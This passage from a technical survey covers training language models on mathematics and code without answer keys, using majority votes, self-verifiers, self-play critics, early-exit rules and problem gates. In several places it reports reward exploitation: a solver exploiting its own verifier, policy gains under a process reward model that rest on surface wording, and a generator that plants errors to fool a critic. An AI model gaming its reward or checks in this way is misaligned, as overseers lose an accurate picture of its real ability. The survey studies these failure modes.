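Rahman and colleagues call this match faithfulness. They measured it by having OpenAI's o3 judge whether the reasoning supported the answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The instructions allowed minor algebra slips, so a solution with two carrying errors that cancel out might well pass.

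Rahman and colleagues then trained models on eight mathematics problems with an answer key. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. But Llama gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.7 for Qwen, and its reasoning supported its correct answers much less often. They conclude that Llama had memorised many of the answers.

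Before training on majority votes, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Full reasoning made the model more faithful and let it improve under the majority vote. It improved most when it had also trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Better reasoning habits may therefore make a vote safer to train on, but the model learned these habits from outside reasoning that Rahman and colleagues had filtered for correct final answers. The extra training also taught the model mathematics, so faithfulness may not fully explain the improvement.

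### Rewarding steps that lead to the answer

CoVo is a method that includes the intermediate steps in the reward. In the formula that He and colleagues give, Con(y) measures how consistently the steps of rollout *y* lead to its final answer, and Vol(y) measures how much they waver. For the G rollouts that share an answer, the reward is

‖(1/G) Σᵢ Con(yᵢ) · (cos Vol(yᵢ), sin Vol(yᵢ))‖

plus a further term. Each rollout is an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, and the reward is the length of the average arrow. Two rollouts with a consistency of 1 and the same volatility earn 1. If their angles differ by 90 degrees, they earn about 0.71.

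CoVo would probably have given the model that answered zero a low score, because the model's steps led to 68.4 and τ₀/k, not zero. But a solver that starts from the same mistake in every rollout and reasons consistently from it could score as high as one that is right, because CoVo uses only the model's own outputs. He et al. class CoVo with the rewards for agreement but did not include it in their comparison of five rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether CoVo collapses later than the others.

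In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to models that look up information over several turns. They group the final answers by meaning and give each group a weight. They then reward a turn if it makes the rollout's final answer more probable, in proportion to the weight of that answer's group.

If the weight were only the group's share of the rollouts, a popular wrong answer would have the most influence, so Hu and colleagues multiply each share by exp(ηr), where *r* measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer and η sets the strength of the correction. If the wrong answer has 60% of the rollouts and the right one has 40%, the right one gets more weight when its *r* minus the wrong answer's *r*, multiplied by η, is above log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

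Hu and colleagues report better results on seven search-based benchmarks than other methods that train without an answer key, and an average close to that of training with one. But the correction relies on retrieved text and on a separate language-inference model to judge the support. For tasks with no retrieval, they suggest using self-consistency or average log-probability as *r* instead, which removes the outside evidence.

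### A critic trained on planted errors

In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", turns a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, judges whether the step is correct. If the critic catches the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed.

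The game needs a way to confirm that an altered step is wrong. Chen and colleagues had a solver finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They accepted the pair only if the solver succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. Counting successes requires a known answer. The test also rejects altered steps that can still lead to the right answer, so the critic gets no practice at catching planted mistakes that later cancel out.

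Chen and colleagues also trained the critic before the game, fine-tuning it on about 21,800 critiques of steps from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled each step. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model wrote the critiques, GPT-4 shortened them, and the researchers used the human labels to choose which ones to keep. The table gives the critic's average accuracy on correct and wrong steps in three human-labelled tests.

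| Stage | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| After one round of self-play | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| After two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |

More than half of the total gain on each test came from fine-tuning. Self-play added a useful 5 to 7 points on average, but on DeltaBench, which contains long chains of thought, the critic caught fewer of the wrong steps after self-play (52.8%, down from 64.0%) while accepting more of the correct ones (68.2%, up from 45.9%). A critic that misses more errors is a worse safeguard, even if its average accuracy is higher.

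Self-play can also stop improving the critic. After one round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on data from this pairing lowered accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues reached 77.7% by instead pairing the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

Chen and colleagues used the critic to guide a solver's search, which improved accuracy, but they did not use it as a training reward. Training a solver against the critic would be a harder test, because the solver could learn to write incorrect steps that the critic accepts.

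Gupta and Joshi studied this danger using a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. They trained a policy with GRPO, using these scores as the reward, and then rephrased its responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward. For example, a score that had risen from 0.40 to 0.80 would drop to about 0.63.

A large part of the reward therefore depended on the surface form of the steps. The figure measures reward rather than accuracy, so the other 57% didn't necessarily come from better reasoning. Rephrasing may also have introduced mistakes or produced wording that the reward model handled poorly. Even so, scoring each step separately doesn't guarantee that a reward tracks the logic of the steps.

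### One model as solver and verifier

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both solver and verifier, without human labels. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. The model then judges up to eight of the solutions that gave this answer. The problem stays in training only if the model approves more than half of them.

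The verifier learns from the same vote. It earns a reward for marking solutions with the majority answer as correct and solutions with the rarest answer as incorrect, with equal numbers of each. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model writes six revisions, and any that reach the majority answer earn a reward.

Pan and colleagues report that verification accuracy rises from around 55% to over 85%, but this is the best case, Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. The other two models reached 81.2% and 77.2% on the same test. Part of the increase comes from the solver's improvement, because a verifier that approves every answer becomes more accurate as more of the answers are right. The table compares the trained Qwen2.5-7B verifier with the better of two fixed verdicts, calling every answer correct or calling every answer wrong. The comparison is based on the assumption that the verdicts cover the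 model's first attempts, as the test procedure suggests.

| Test | Verification before | Verification after | First attempts correct, after | Best fixed verdict, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.0% | 86.5% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| AMC | 30.9% | 70.9% | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 58.8% | 14.6% | 85.4% |
| GPQA | 35.7% | 58.4% | 36.2% | 63.8% |

The verifier scores about 10 points above the fixed verdict on MATH500 and 18 above it on AMC, but below it on the two harder tests. The 86.5% on one test is therefore a poor summary of how well the model can check its work. The verifier's verdicts on the harder tests can still be useful, because rejecting every answer gives a training program no way to choose which ones to keep.

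The verifier became much better at filtering out wrong samples during training, but it still missed many. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it removed about 22% of wrong samples at first and nearly 50% by the end, while discarding about 5% of the correct ones. If 30 of 100 labels are wrong, a filter with the final rates leaves 15 wrong labels among about 82, so the error rate drops from 30% to 18%.

The method also improved the solver, whose average accuracy on first attempts was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL, the plain majority-vote method. Removing the filter lowered the MATH500 score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 69.0% to 67.1%, but leaving the verifier untrained lowered it to 64.6%, about the same as TTRL's 65.1%. Practice at verification may therefore have helped more than the filter did. The comparison with TTRL is slightly uneven because Pan and colleagues gave their method a looser limit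 on upward changes in token probability. Training lasted only two epochs, so it is not known whether the verifier prevents a later collapse.

Answers are judged right or wrong entirely by how often they occur. Suppose the solver makes the same mistake in most of its rollouts on a problem. If the verifier rejects most of the solutions, the problem leaves the training set and the verifier learns nothing from it. If it approves most of them, training rewards the approvals and penalises the few verdicts that correctly rejected the mistake. The verifier therefore has to learn to recognise majority mistakes from other problems, where the majority answer is right.

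This can work because the verifier reads one solution at a time without seeing the vote, so it has to find signs of good reasoning in the text. When Pan and colleagues removed the verifier's extended reasoning before its verdict, its responses shrank within 100 steps to little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and it became less accurate. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also improved from 58.6 to 70.0 on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a separate test of judging solutions, so some of the skill carries over. Mistakes the model makes on many problems remain the hardest for it to catch, because the vote keeps labelling them correct.

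### When checking is easier than solving

Some problems take a long search to solve but a short calculation to check. He et al. studied one such problem, the Countdown task, in which a solver combines given numbers to reach a target. To reach 93 from 4, 7 and 25, it can write 4 × 25 − 7. With four numbers, each used once, there are 7,680 ways to write the expression (24 orders, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets), but checking a proposed expression takes three operations.

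He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these problems. Each model wrote a solution and then, given a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. Both models reached higher accuracy with this judgment as the reward than with average log-probability. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, as the solver began to exploit the verifier, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising.

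The paper doesn't make clear how much an exact scoring program also contributed to the reward. The program can't have determined the reward alone, because reward accuracy would then have been 1 throughout. But any contribution from it would be an external check, so the experiment is weaker evidence for self-verification than the accuracy curves suggest.

In a further test, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%. A simple check therefore does not guarantee a good verdict, because the model still has to carry it out properly.

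Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check, because the problem states the exact condition an answer must meet. Equations have the same advantage, since a solver can substitute its answer and see whether both sides match. But the obvious way to check a calculation such as 27 × 4 − 18 × 3 is to do it again. Word problems are even harder to check, because a model that misreads the question can write the wrong equation, solve it correctly and confirm the result by substitution.

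A model can catch its own mistake if the check relies on something other than the skill that failed. A model that always carries a 3 will get 118 again if it repeats 27 × 4. But 27 is a multiple of 9, so the product must be one too, and 118 is not. If the model knows this rule and thinks to apply it, it can detect the error. A model cannot catch a mistaken belief this way if the belief affects both the solution and every check the model would try.

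Better solvers can also make checking harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that works without reference answers. The share of wrong responses it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The study did not train models against the verifier, but self-play creates both conditions when it strengthens the solver and rewards the proposer for harder problems.

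## Ending a single line of reasoning

An early-exit rule ends a chain of thought once an interim answer looks settled. An adaptive-sampling rule stops drawing rollouts once the vote looks decided. Researchers designed both for models that have finished training. Both save a lot of computation, but that doesn't show that they filter out wrong answers, since a model can settle on a wrong answer.

### How CoDE-Stop ends a chain

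*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2026) introduces an early-exit rule called CoDE-Stop. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before reconsidering something, and CoDE-Stop uses the word to divide a chain into steps. At each step, it prompts the model for an interim answer and measures confidence as the average probability of that answer's tokens. It stops the reasoning when confidence is high enough or has been unstable for too long.

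The threshold for high confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first two steps and then stays there. A step counts as unstable if 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is below 0.55. That expression is where confidence would go next if the latest change repeated itself, so a confidence of 0.7 is fine after 0.6 but unstable after 0.9. The unstable steps add up to a degeneration score,

Dₖ = Σᵢ vᵢ (1 + log(Tₖ/Tᵢ)),

where vᵢ is 1 for an unstable step and 0 otherwise, and Tᵢ is the number of tokens written by step *i*. The chain ends when Dₖ reaches a limit τ.

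Early instability adds more to the score than later instability, and its contribution keeps growing as the chain gets longer. Suppose all steps are equally long and only the third and fourth are unstable. The score is 2.7 at step 5 and passes 5.3, the limit for Qwen3-4B on AIME, at step 19 without any further instability. The score therefore partly measures length. When Hosseini and colleagues normalised the weights to remove this effect, the savings almost disappeared.

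They chose the settings on 40 competition problems with known answers, then scaled τ to the average number of steps on each benchmark. The table gives averages over AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, CoDE-Stop | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 76.9% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 78.1% | 43% |
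| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 63.3% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2% | 71.3% | 19% |

These savings are net of the tokens spent on interim answers. Counting only the reasoning tokens gives savings of 25% to 50%, the range in the paper's abstract.

### Wrong and confident early

The method grew out of a comparison of correct and incorrect chains. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's correct chains averaged 12,000 tokens and its wrong ones more than 25,000. But these averages pool easy and hard problems, and hard problems produce both longer chains and more mistakes. They don't show that the shorter of two attempts at the same problem is more likely to be right, which is the comparison that matters in GRPO. Confidence often rose early in correct chains and tended to fluctuate in wrong ones. It also tended to rise as wrong chains went on, so late confidence was a poor guide to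 whether a chain was correct.

If a chain reaches a wrong answer early with high confidence, CoDE-Stop ends it and returns that answer before the degeneration score can build up or the model can correct the error. With Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond, CoDE-Stop cut tokens by 63%, but accuracy fell from 65.2% to 54.2%. Accuracy also fell, to 56.0%, with DEER, an earlier method that stops only on high confidence, so most of the loss probably comes from confident exits.

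CoDE-Stop prompts for a final answer whichever condition ends the chain, so an unstable chain doesn't lead to an abstention either. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) has a second threshold for giving up on chains that seem hopeless. This threshold is a minimum confidence that rises as the chain gets longer, so a confident mistake would pass it too.

Confidence is an even worse guide to whether more reasoning would help. *LEV* (2026) studies looped models, which repeat an internal computation instead of writing a longer chain. When one model stopped after a single pass, its answers were 94.8% correct in the calibration set but only 78.9% correct in a new set, at almost the same confidence. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, but it separated the mistakes that further steps would fix from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.61.

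### What LearnStop guarantees

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, asked Qwen3-32B about two people whose ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The question was how old the older person will be in ten years, and the right answer is 109. The model answered 99, the older person's current age, both before any reasoning and after 128 tokens. Its next answers were 112, 119 and, after 512 tokens, 109, which it kept until the chain ended at 1,060 tokens. A rule that stopped when two consecutive answers agreed would have returned 99.

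The stopping rule LearnStop prompts the model for an interim answer at up to 14 fixed points in the chain of reasoning. At each point, a logistic regression uses eight features to estimate the probability that stopping is safe. The features cover the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in its current answer, how consistently it has given that answer, and how often words such as "wait" appear. LearnStop ends the chain at the first point where the probability exceeds a threshold.

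Early exit loses a question if the early answer is wrong but full reasoning would get it right. Stopping is called "safe" here if it doesn't lose the question, so it is always safe on questions that full reasoning would get wrong.

Dong and colleagues choose the threshold by testing candidates on labelled questions, from the most cautious to the least. If a candidate loses *k* of *n* questions, they calculate the probability of losing *k* or fewer if its true rate of loss were 5%. The candidate passes if that probability is at most 5%, and testing ends at the first failure. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that early exit loses at most 5% of all questions, and so lowers accuracy by at most five points, provided that later questions come from the same distribution.

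The guarantee doesn't limit the total number of wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B got about 40% wrong with full reasoning. With early exit, it could get 45% wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

LearnStop also needs many labelled questions. Dong and colleagues used 348 or 500 to train each classifier and another 99 to 660 to calibrate the threshold. With 50 training questions, LearnStop kept less than half of its advantage over a fixed token limit in four of the seven settings where it had one. Calibration requires at least 59 questions, because with fewer, even observing no losses doesn't rule out a 5% loss rate.

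The fixed limit, which cuts off every chain at the same length, saved nearly as many tokens as LearnStop under the same guarantee, an average of 20.5% against 22.7%. A policy that chose among four single signals, including confidence, saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of 15 settings. Dong and colleagues explain that a signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to meet the target, so it stops few chains early.

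A self-play program has no labels, but it could still obtain a related guarantee. If stopping early gives a wrong answer where the full chain would have given a right one, the two answers must differ. The rate of such losses therefore can't exceed the rate at which the two answers differ, which the program could estimate by running some chains to the end. This would show only that answers had settled, not that they were correct.

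Even that guarantee would be hard to maintain, because the problems in self-play change. A proposer that earns more for harder problems pushes toward ones that need longer chains. When Dong and colleagues moved LearnStop from one benchmark to another, its losses exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 cases, and 16 of those were among the 22 moves to a benchmark with longer chains. LearnStop with Qwen3-8B lost 21.6% of the questions when moved from GSM8K to MATH-500. Recalibrating on labelled questions from the new benchmark brought the losses below the target in all 44 cases.

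### When to stop sampling

Adaptive-sampling rules base the decision to stop on the votes instead of the chain. Adaptive Self-Consistency draws one rollout at a time and stops when the leading answer has an estimated chance of at least 95% of being the model's most common answer. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency draws five at a time and stops when all five give the same answer. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (Dai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces such fixed rules with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

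The controller's inputs are the vote counts of the five most common answers, the total number of rollouts and the entropy of the counts. It can stop or add one, two or four more rollouts, up to a limit of 32. At the end, its reward is +1 if the leading answer matches a target and −1 otherwise, with a small penalty for each extra rollout. The usual target is the answer that would win if sampling continued to 32 rollouts, which Dai and colleagues call the running majority. They also trained controllers using the majority answer from 128 rollouts or the correct answer as the target.

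The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B-Instruct over three sets of competition problems.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Rollouts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None (full vote) | 54.8% | 32.0 |
| Adaptive Self-Consistency | 54.8% | 15.3 |
| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | 54.4% | 20.3 |
| Controller, target is the vote of 32 | 54.6% | 10.9 |
| Controller, target is the vote of 128 | 54.6% | 11.7 |
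| Controller, target is the correct answer | 53.7% | 17.0 |

The controller trained on correct answers did worse on both measures. Its inputs describe only how the answers are spread, and the same spread can occur whether the leading answer is right or wrong. Stopping can therefore earn +1 on one problem and −1 on another with the same inputs, which Dai and colleagues describe as noise in the training signal. The answer counts predict the winner of the vote of 32 much better than they predict whether the leading answer is correct.

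In principle, the truth is still at least as good a target as the vote. With enough data, a controller trained on correct answers should find the most accurate rule that the counts allow for a given amount of compute. Dai and colleagues trained on 200 problems and tested on different ones, so noise and poor transfer could both explain the gap.

These rules do little to filter out mistakes in the full vote. For Qwen3-0.6B, the full vote was right on only 23.0% of problems, and the controller reached the same accuracy with 38% fewer rollouts.

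Formal guarantees for stopping a vote have the same limit, because a wrong answer can meet the conditions they certify. *CITE* (2026) certifies that the chosen answer is the model's most frequent one, and the guarantee holds even if the program checks the vote after every rollout and stops as soon as the test passes. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) certifies the stronger claim that the model gives the answer with probability greater than one half.

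Certificates of this kind usually assume independent rollouts. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) warns that if the rollouts are correlated, a test can certify a claim other than the intended one. For example, if all the rollouts continue from the same opening steps, the vote may show which answer the model gives most often after those steps rather than overall.

### If the solver trains under the rule

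The experiments on CoDE-Stop, LearnStop and the sampling controller all used fixed models. In a self-play loop, the stopping rule would also determine which text the solver trains on. If most rollouts on the question about ages stopped at 128 tokens with the answer 99, the vote would make 99 the pseudo-label, and GRPO would reinforce the short chains that led to it. Those rollouts would not contain the later steps that reached 109, so training on them could not reinforce those steps.

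Training could also make the solver confident sooner, because confidence rewards and majority votes both tend to strengthen the answers it already favours. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of vote-based labels kept falling before the model's performance collapsed. A threshold that worked at the start of training could therefore let through more mistakes later.

In the earlier example, a wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.40, and three ideal updates raise that probability to 0.93. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency would stop at once if the first five rollouts all gave this answer. The chance of that is 1% before any update and 11%, 40% and 70% after the first, second and third. The rule would save more computation after each update because the solver would give the wrong answer more consistently.

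*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tests a stopping rule while training an agent with GRPO on customer-service tasks. A predictor compares each partial rollout with earlier successes and failures on the same task. When the prediction is sufficiently certain, the program ends the rollout and uses the prediction as the reward. This cut training computation by up to 47.3%, with a success rate within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO's. However, unlike self-play without an external check, the method trains its predictor on true outcomes and needs labelled rollouts for each new task. The predictor's inputs are the agent's actions and the environment's responses, not the model's confidence.

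*ECHO* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) comes closer to the self-play case because it trains on a majority vote without an answer key. It grows rollouts as branches of a tree and cuts off a branch if its confidence falls too low or keeps declining to a low level, or if its entropy repeatedly jumps. The paper reports consistent gains on mathematical and visual reasoning. But cutting hesitant branches can also change the vote for the worse. If four branches lead to the right answer and three to the same wrong one, cutting two hesitant branches from the first group makes the wrong answer win 3–2.

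ECHO tests abandoning a line of reasoning when confidence is low, not accepting an answer early when confidence is high (early exit). A limited literature search found no experiment that used early exit during training without an answer key. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same vote reward and use early exit in only one. In the other copy, the program would record the answer at the point where the rule would have stopped the chain, then let the chain continue. Scoring both copies' early answers against an answer key kept out of training could then show whether confident early answers became less accurate, and whether early exit made the decline worse.

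## Withholding the reward on doubtful problems

A gate determines whether a problem or rollout can affect training, while a reward determines the direction of the update. If a gate excludes a problem, GRPO makes no update on it, just as when every rollout in the group gets the same reward. But if only the doubtful rollouts get a reward of 0 and others in the group get 1, the doubtful ones get a negative advantage and become less likely. When a label is doubtful, the training program should therefore leave out the whole group.

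A program can also keep a doubtful problem but give it less weight. The weight has to multiply the advantages, because GRPO would cancel a weight on the rewards. If every reward in a group shrinks to a tenth, so does their standard deviation, and dividing by it restores the original advantages.

### Gates based on the model's own answers

The simplest gate withholds the reward unless enough rollouts give the same answer. With eight rollouts and a threshold of 75%, at least six must agree. Some doubtful problems still pass by chance. If each rollout has a 0.60 probability of giving the same wrong answer, that answer gets six or more votes 32% of the time. The resulting errors can be severe, because when seven rollouts share a wrong answer, GRPO heavily penalises the one correct rollout.

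R-Zero keeps a problem only if three to seven of ten answers match. The upper limit excludes the problems whose labels are most likely to be right.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an agreement gate with a small answer key. Its method, EasyRL, uses 20,000 mathematics problems, and 2,000 of the easier ones come with true answers. The model trains on those first, then answers each of the 18,000 harder problems twice. A problem enters training if the two answers match. If they differ but the entropy of the proposed answers is at most 0.3, the model reviews its answers and settles on one. If the entropy is higher, EasyRL holds the problem for the next round. The labelled problems stay in the training set for all three rounds.

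Two matching answers are weak evidence that the answer is right. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.35, two samples agree on the wrong answer 16% of the time and on the right one 12%. The entropy limit of 0.3 is much stricter, requiring about 91% agreement when there are only two distinct answers. Two samples that disagree have an entropy of 0.69, so the review step needs either more samples or a looser limit.

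The method worked well in the published runs. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.5% to 50.6%. Training on the 2,000 labelled problems alone raised it to 43.3%, and training on true answers to all 20,000 raised it to 49.5%. The method's 1.1-point lead over training on all the true answers is small. Each model attempted each of the 30 AIME problems once, and solving one more adds 0.67 points to the average, so the lead is equivalent to fewer than two AIME problems.

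Yu and colleagues also tried training without an answer key straight after the warm-up, with no selection of problems. This lowered the 7B model's average over six benchmarks from 47.2% to 43.3%, and a 1.5B model's from 36.9% to 31.6%. Selection therefore helps, but EasyRL doesn't test an agreement gate alone, because every round also includes 2,000 problems with true answers.

### Weighting by hidden states

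A vote or a confidence score uses only what the model outputs. *SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority-vote reward unchanged but weights each advantage using the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers the model computes internally while writing.

SpeCal averages the hidden states of each rollout into one vector and then measures how the eight vectors in a group differ. The spectral mass *m* is their total spread around the group's average. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which they spread. Dividing it by seven, the maximum for eight rollouts, gives a value η between 0 and 1. The weight for the group is

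m × exp(−(η − 0.45)² / (2 × 0.25²)).

The weight is highest when the rollouts differ along about three directions. The exponential factor is 0.47 when all the variation lies along one direction and 0.09 when it is spread evenly over all seven. Tang and colleagues regard a group with little variation as having nothing to compare, and one with variation in every direction as a set of unrelated attempts.

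SpeCal also weights each rollout based on how much of its difference from the others lies along their main directions of variation. It compares this amount with the group's average and limits the result to between 0.25 and 2.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | SpeCal | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.5% | 42.7% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.7% | 47.9% | 50.3% | 51.1% |

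The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding SpeCal to three confidence rewards also improved their results. However, the published settings are the ones that scored best on the benchmarks in each series of tests, so some of the gain may come from using an answer key to choose them. The main experiments compare final accuracy and don't test whether SpeCal delays collapse in a long run.

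Tang and colleagues prove that hidden states and answers together carry at least as much information about a label's reliability as the answers alone, which is true of any additional data. The result answers part of the earlier argument that two problems with the same votes must get the same treatment, because their hidden states can differ. But the proof doesn't show that spread and rank are the features that distinguish right majorities from wrong ones.

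SpeCal also can't change the sign of an advantage, so it still reinforces a wrong majority answer, only more or less strongly. If five rollouts make the same mistake by the same method, their hidden states are probably similar, which may raise each other's weights.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Training on votes or confidence raises the quantity that these gates measure. Under the odds formula for an ideal update with β = 1, the probability of a wrong majority answer rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after one update and to 0.92 after two. A 75% threshold would therefore exclude the answer at first but admit it after one update.

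A problem that fails the gate doesn't get that update, so its majority has to grow in some other way. The problem may pass by luck. In the example with eight rollouts, it has a 32% chance of passing on its first visit, and a full update would raise that chance to 80% for the next. Training on the rest of the batch can also strengthen the wrong answer, and in self-play the proposer may write similar problems that do pass the gate.

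Raising the threshold over time helps only briefly. A 75% threshold would have to rise to 89% after one ideal update, and to 96% after two, to keep excluding the same problems. With eight rollouts, the only result above 89% is full agreement, which gives GRPO nothing to train on. R-Zero partly avoids this by using separate rollouts for the label and the update, but those rollouts would also agree more and more often.

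The votes alone are not enough to set the right schedule, because correct majorities grow at the same rate as wrong ones. If twice as many problems pass the gate as a week earlier, the solver may have improved or may only have become more consistent. CoVerRL's filter evaluates the solutions instead of relying on a vote threshold, but the vote also trains the verifier that evaluates them.

R-Zero's upper limit offers some accidental protection by dropping problems from the training set when at least eight of ten votes agree. Once a wrong answer has a probability of 0.80, it reaches that limit 68% of the time, but by then training has strengthened the mistake.

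### A gate that runs the program

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of problems matters more for stability than the choice of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver had to predict the output. In a second task, the programs were short expressions in an artificial language that the model could not have seen in pretraining. The language had 15 operators and two integer variables.

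With the gate on, the training program admitted a Python program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. It admitted an expression in the artificial language only if the expression gave a value at each of 25 test inputs, which excluded expressions that divide by zero at any of them. With the gate off, the training program admitted anything it could parse.

Pu and colleagues varied the solver's and proposer's rewards separately. The solver's checked reward was 1 for matching the program's real output, and its self-computed reward was the share of the 16 rollouts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was higher when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

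| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Checked | Checked | 71% | 61% |
| On | Checked | Self-computed | 67% | 63% |
| On | Self-computed | Self-computed | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Checked | Checked | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Self-computed | Checked | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Checked | Self-computed | 0.2% | 38% |
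| Off | Self-computed | Self-computed | 0.7% | 18% |

On the Python task, the gate mattered far more than the reward. Every run with the gate improved, and every run without it ended near zero. Without the gate, the self-computed reward led the solver to agree on wrong answers within about 200 steps. The checked reward also failed without the gate, but because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how decimals were displayed, so the actual output was no longer a reliable answer.

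In the artificial language, which avoids ambiguous outputs, the self-computed reward still led to collapse without the gate, but the checked solver reward did not. The gains with the gate on are less certain because the test had only 150 problems, which gives an accuracy near 60% a standard error of about 4 points.

#### What the gate checks

The Python gate checks only that the problem has a definite answer, not whether the solver's answer is correct. Training stayed stable when both rewards were self-computed, even though those rewards did not depend on whether an answer was right.

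But the gate has to run the program, which produces the right answer, so anyone who can apply this gate could also use the ground-truth reward. The experiment shows that an oracle can be useful for selecting problems even if the reward doesn't use it, which is different from training without an oracle.

A word problem has no code that can be run to check it. If a question gives a train's speed but not its travel time, a solver might still assume one hour in every rollout, and the resulting answer would win the vote.

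Removing ill-defined problems isn't always enough either. People wrote the DAPO problems, which have definite answers, so a gate like this one would presumably admit nearly all of them. The majority vote still led to collapse on DAPO in the runs by Shafayat and colleagues and by He and colleagues. The runs by Pu and colleagues may have stayed stable because of the task, the model or the length of training. They lasted up to 700 steps with eight solver problems per step, or at most 5,600 groups of rollouts, while the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO did not peak until it had seen at least 6,400 problems. The claim by Pu and colleagues that a strict gate is sufficient for stability holds for the runs they tested, but longer ones could still collapse.

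#### Letting some bad programs in

To test how strict the gate needs to be, Pu and colleagues admitted a fraction ε of the programs that failed the check. Both rewards were self-computed.

| Failed programs admitted (ε) | Accuracy on the Python task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

At 5%, the gap between the self-computed reward and true accuracy on the training problems had grown from 0.16 to 0.44, an early sign of trouble, but test accuracy had barely changed. The later failure also didn't show in the average over several kinds of tests, which was still 32.9% at 40%, slightly above its starting value.

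The percentages are the share of failed programs that get in, and the share of bad problems in the training set can be much higher. If half of all proposals fail, admitting 20% of the failures makes 17% of the training set bad. If 90% fail, admitting only 5% of the failures makes 31% of it bad. If the proposer gets worse, the share of bad problems can therefore rise even when the gate's error rate stays the same.

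Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for the first 150 steps, followed by a 5% leak (ε = 5%). By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict throughout. They conclude that loosening the gate does harm even after the model has stabilised. However, the run with a 5% leak from the start did much better than this one, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

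It is also unclear why the gate works. On Python with the gate off, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer had a checked reward than when it had a self-computed one. Pu and colleagues suggest that the checked reward led to cleaner programs, on which rollouts reach a wrong consensus more easily. But the gate also selects clean programs, and the solver stayed stable with the gate on, so clean programs alone can't explain the faster collapse.

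A strict gate also doesn't keep training productive indefinitely. Late in the run, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training set, and accuracy stopped improving once the solver had exhausted the older problems. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to the requirement that problems match the solver's level. Loosening the gate did not help, and they recommend occasionally adding outside problems.

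### True labels for some problems

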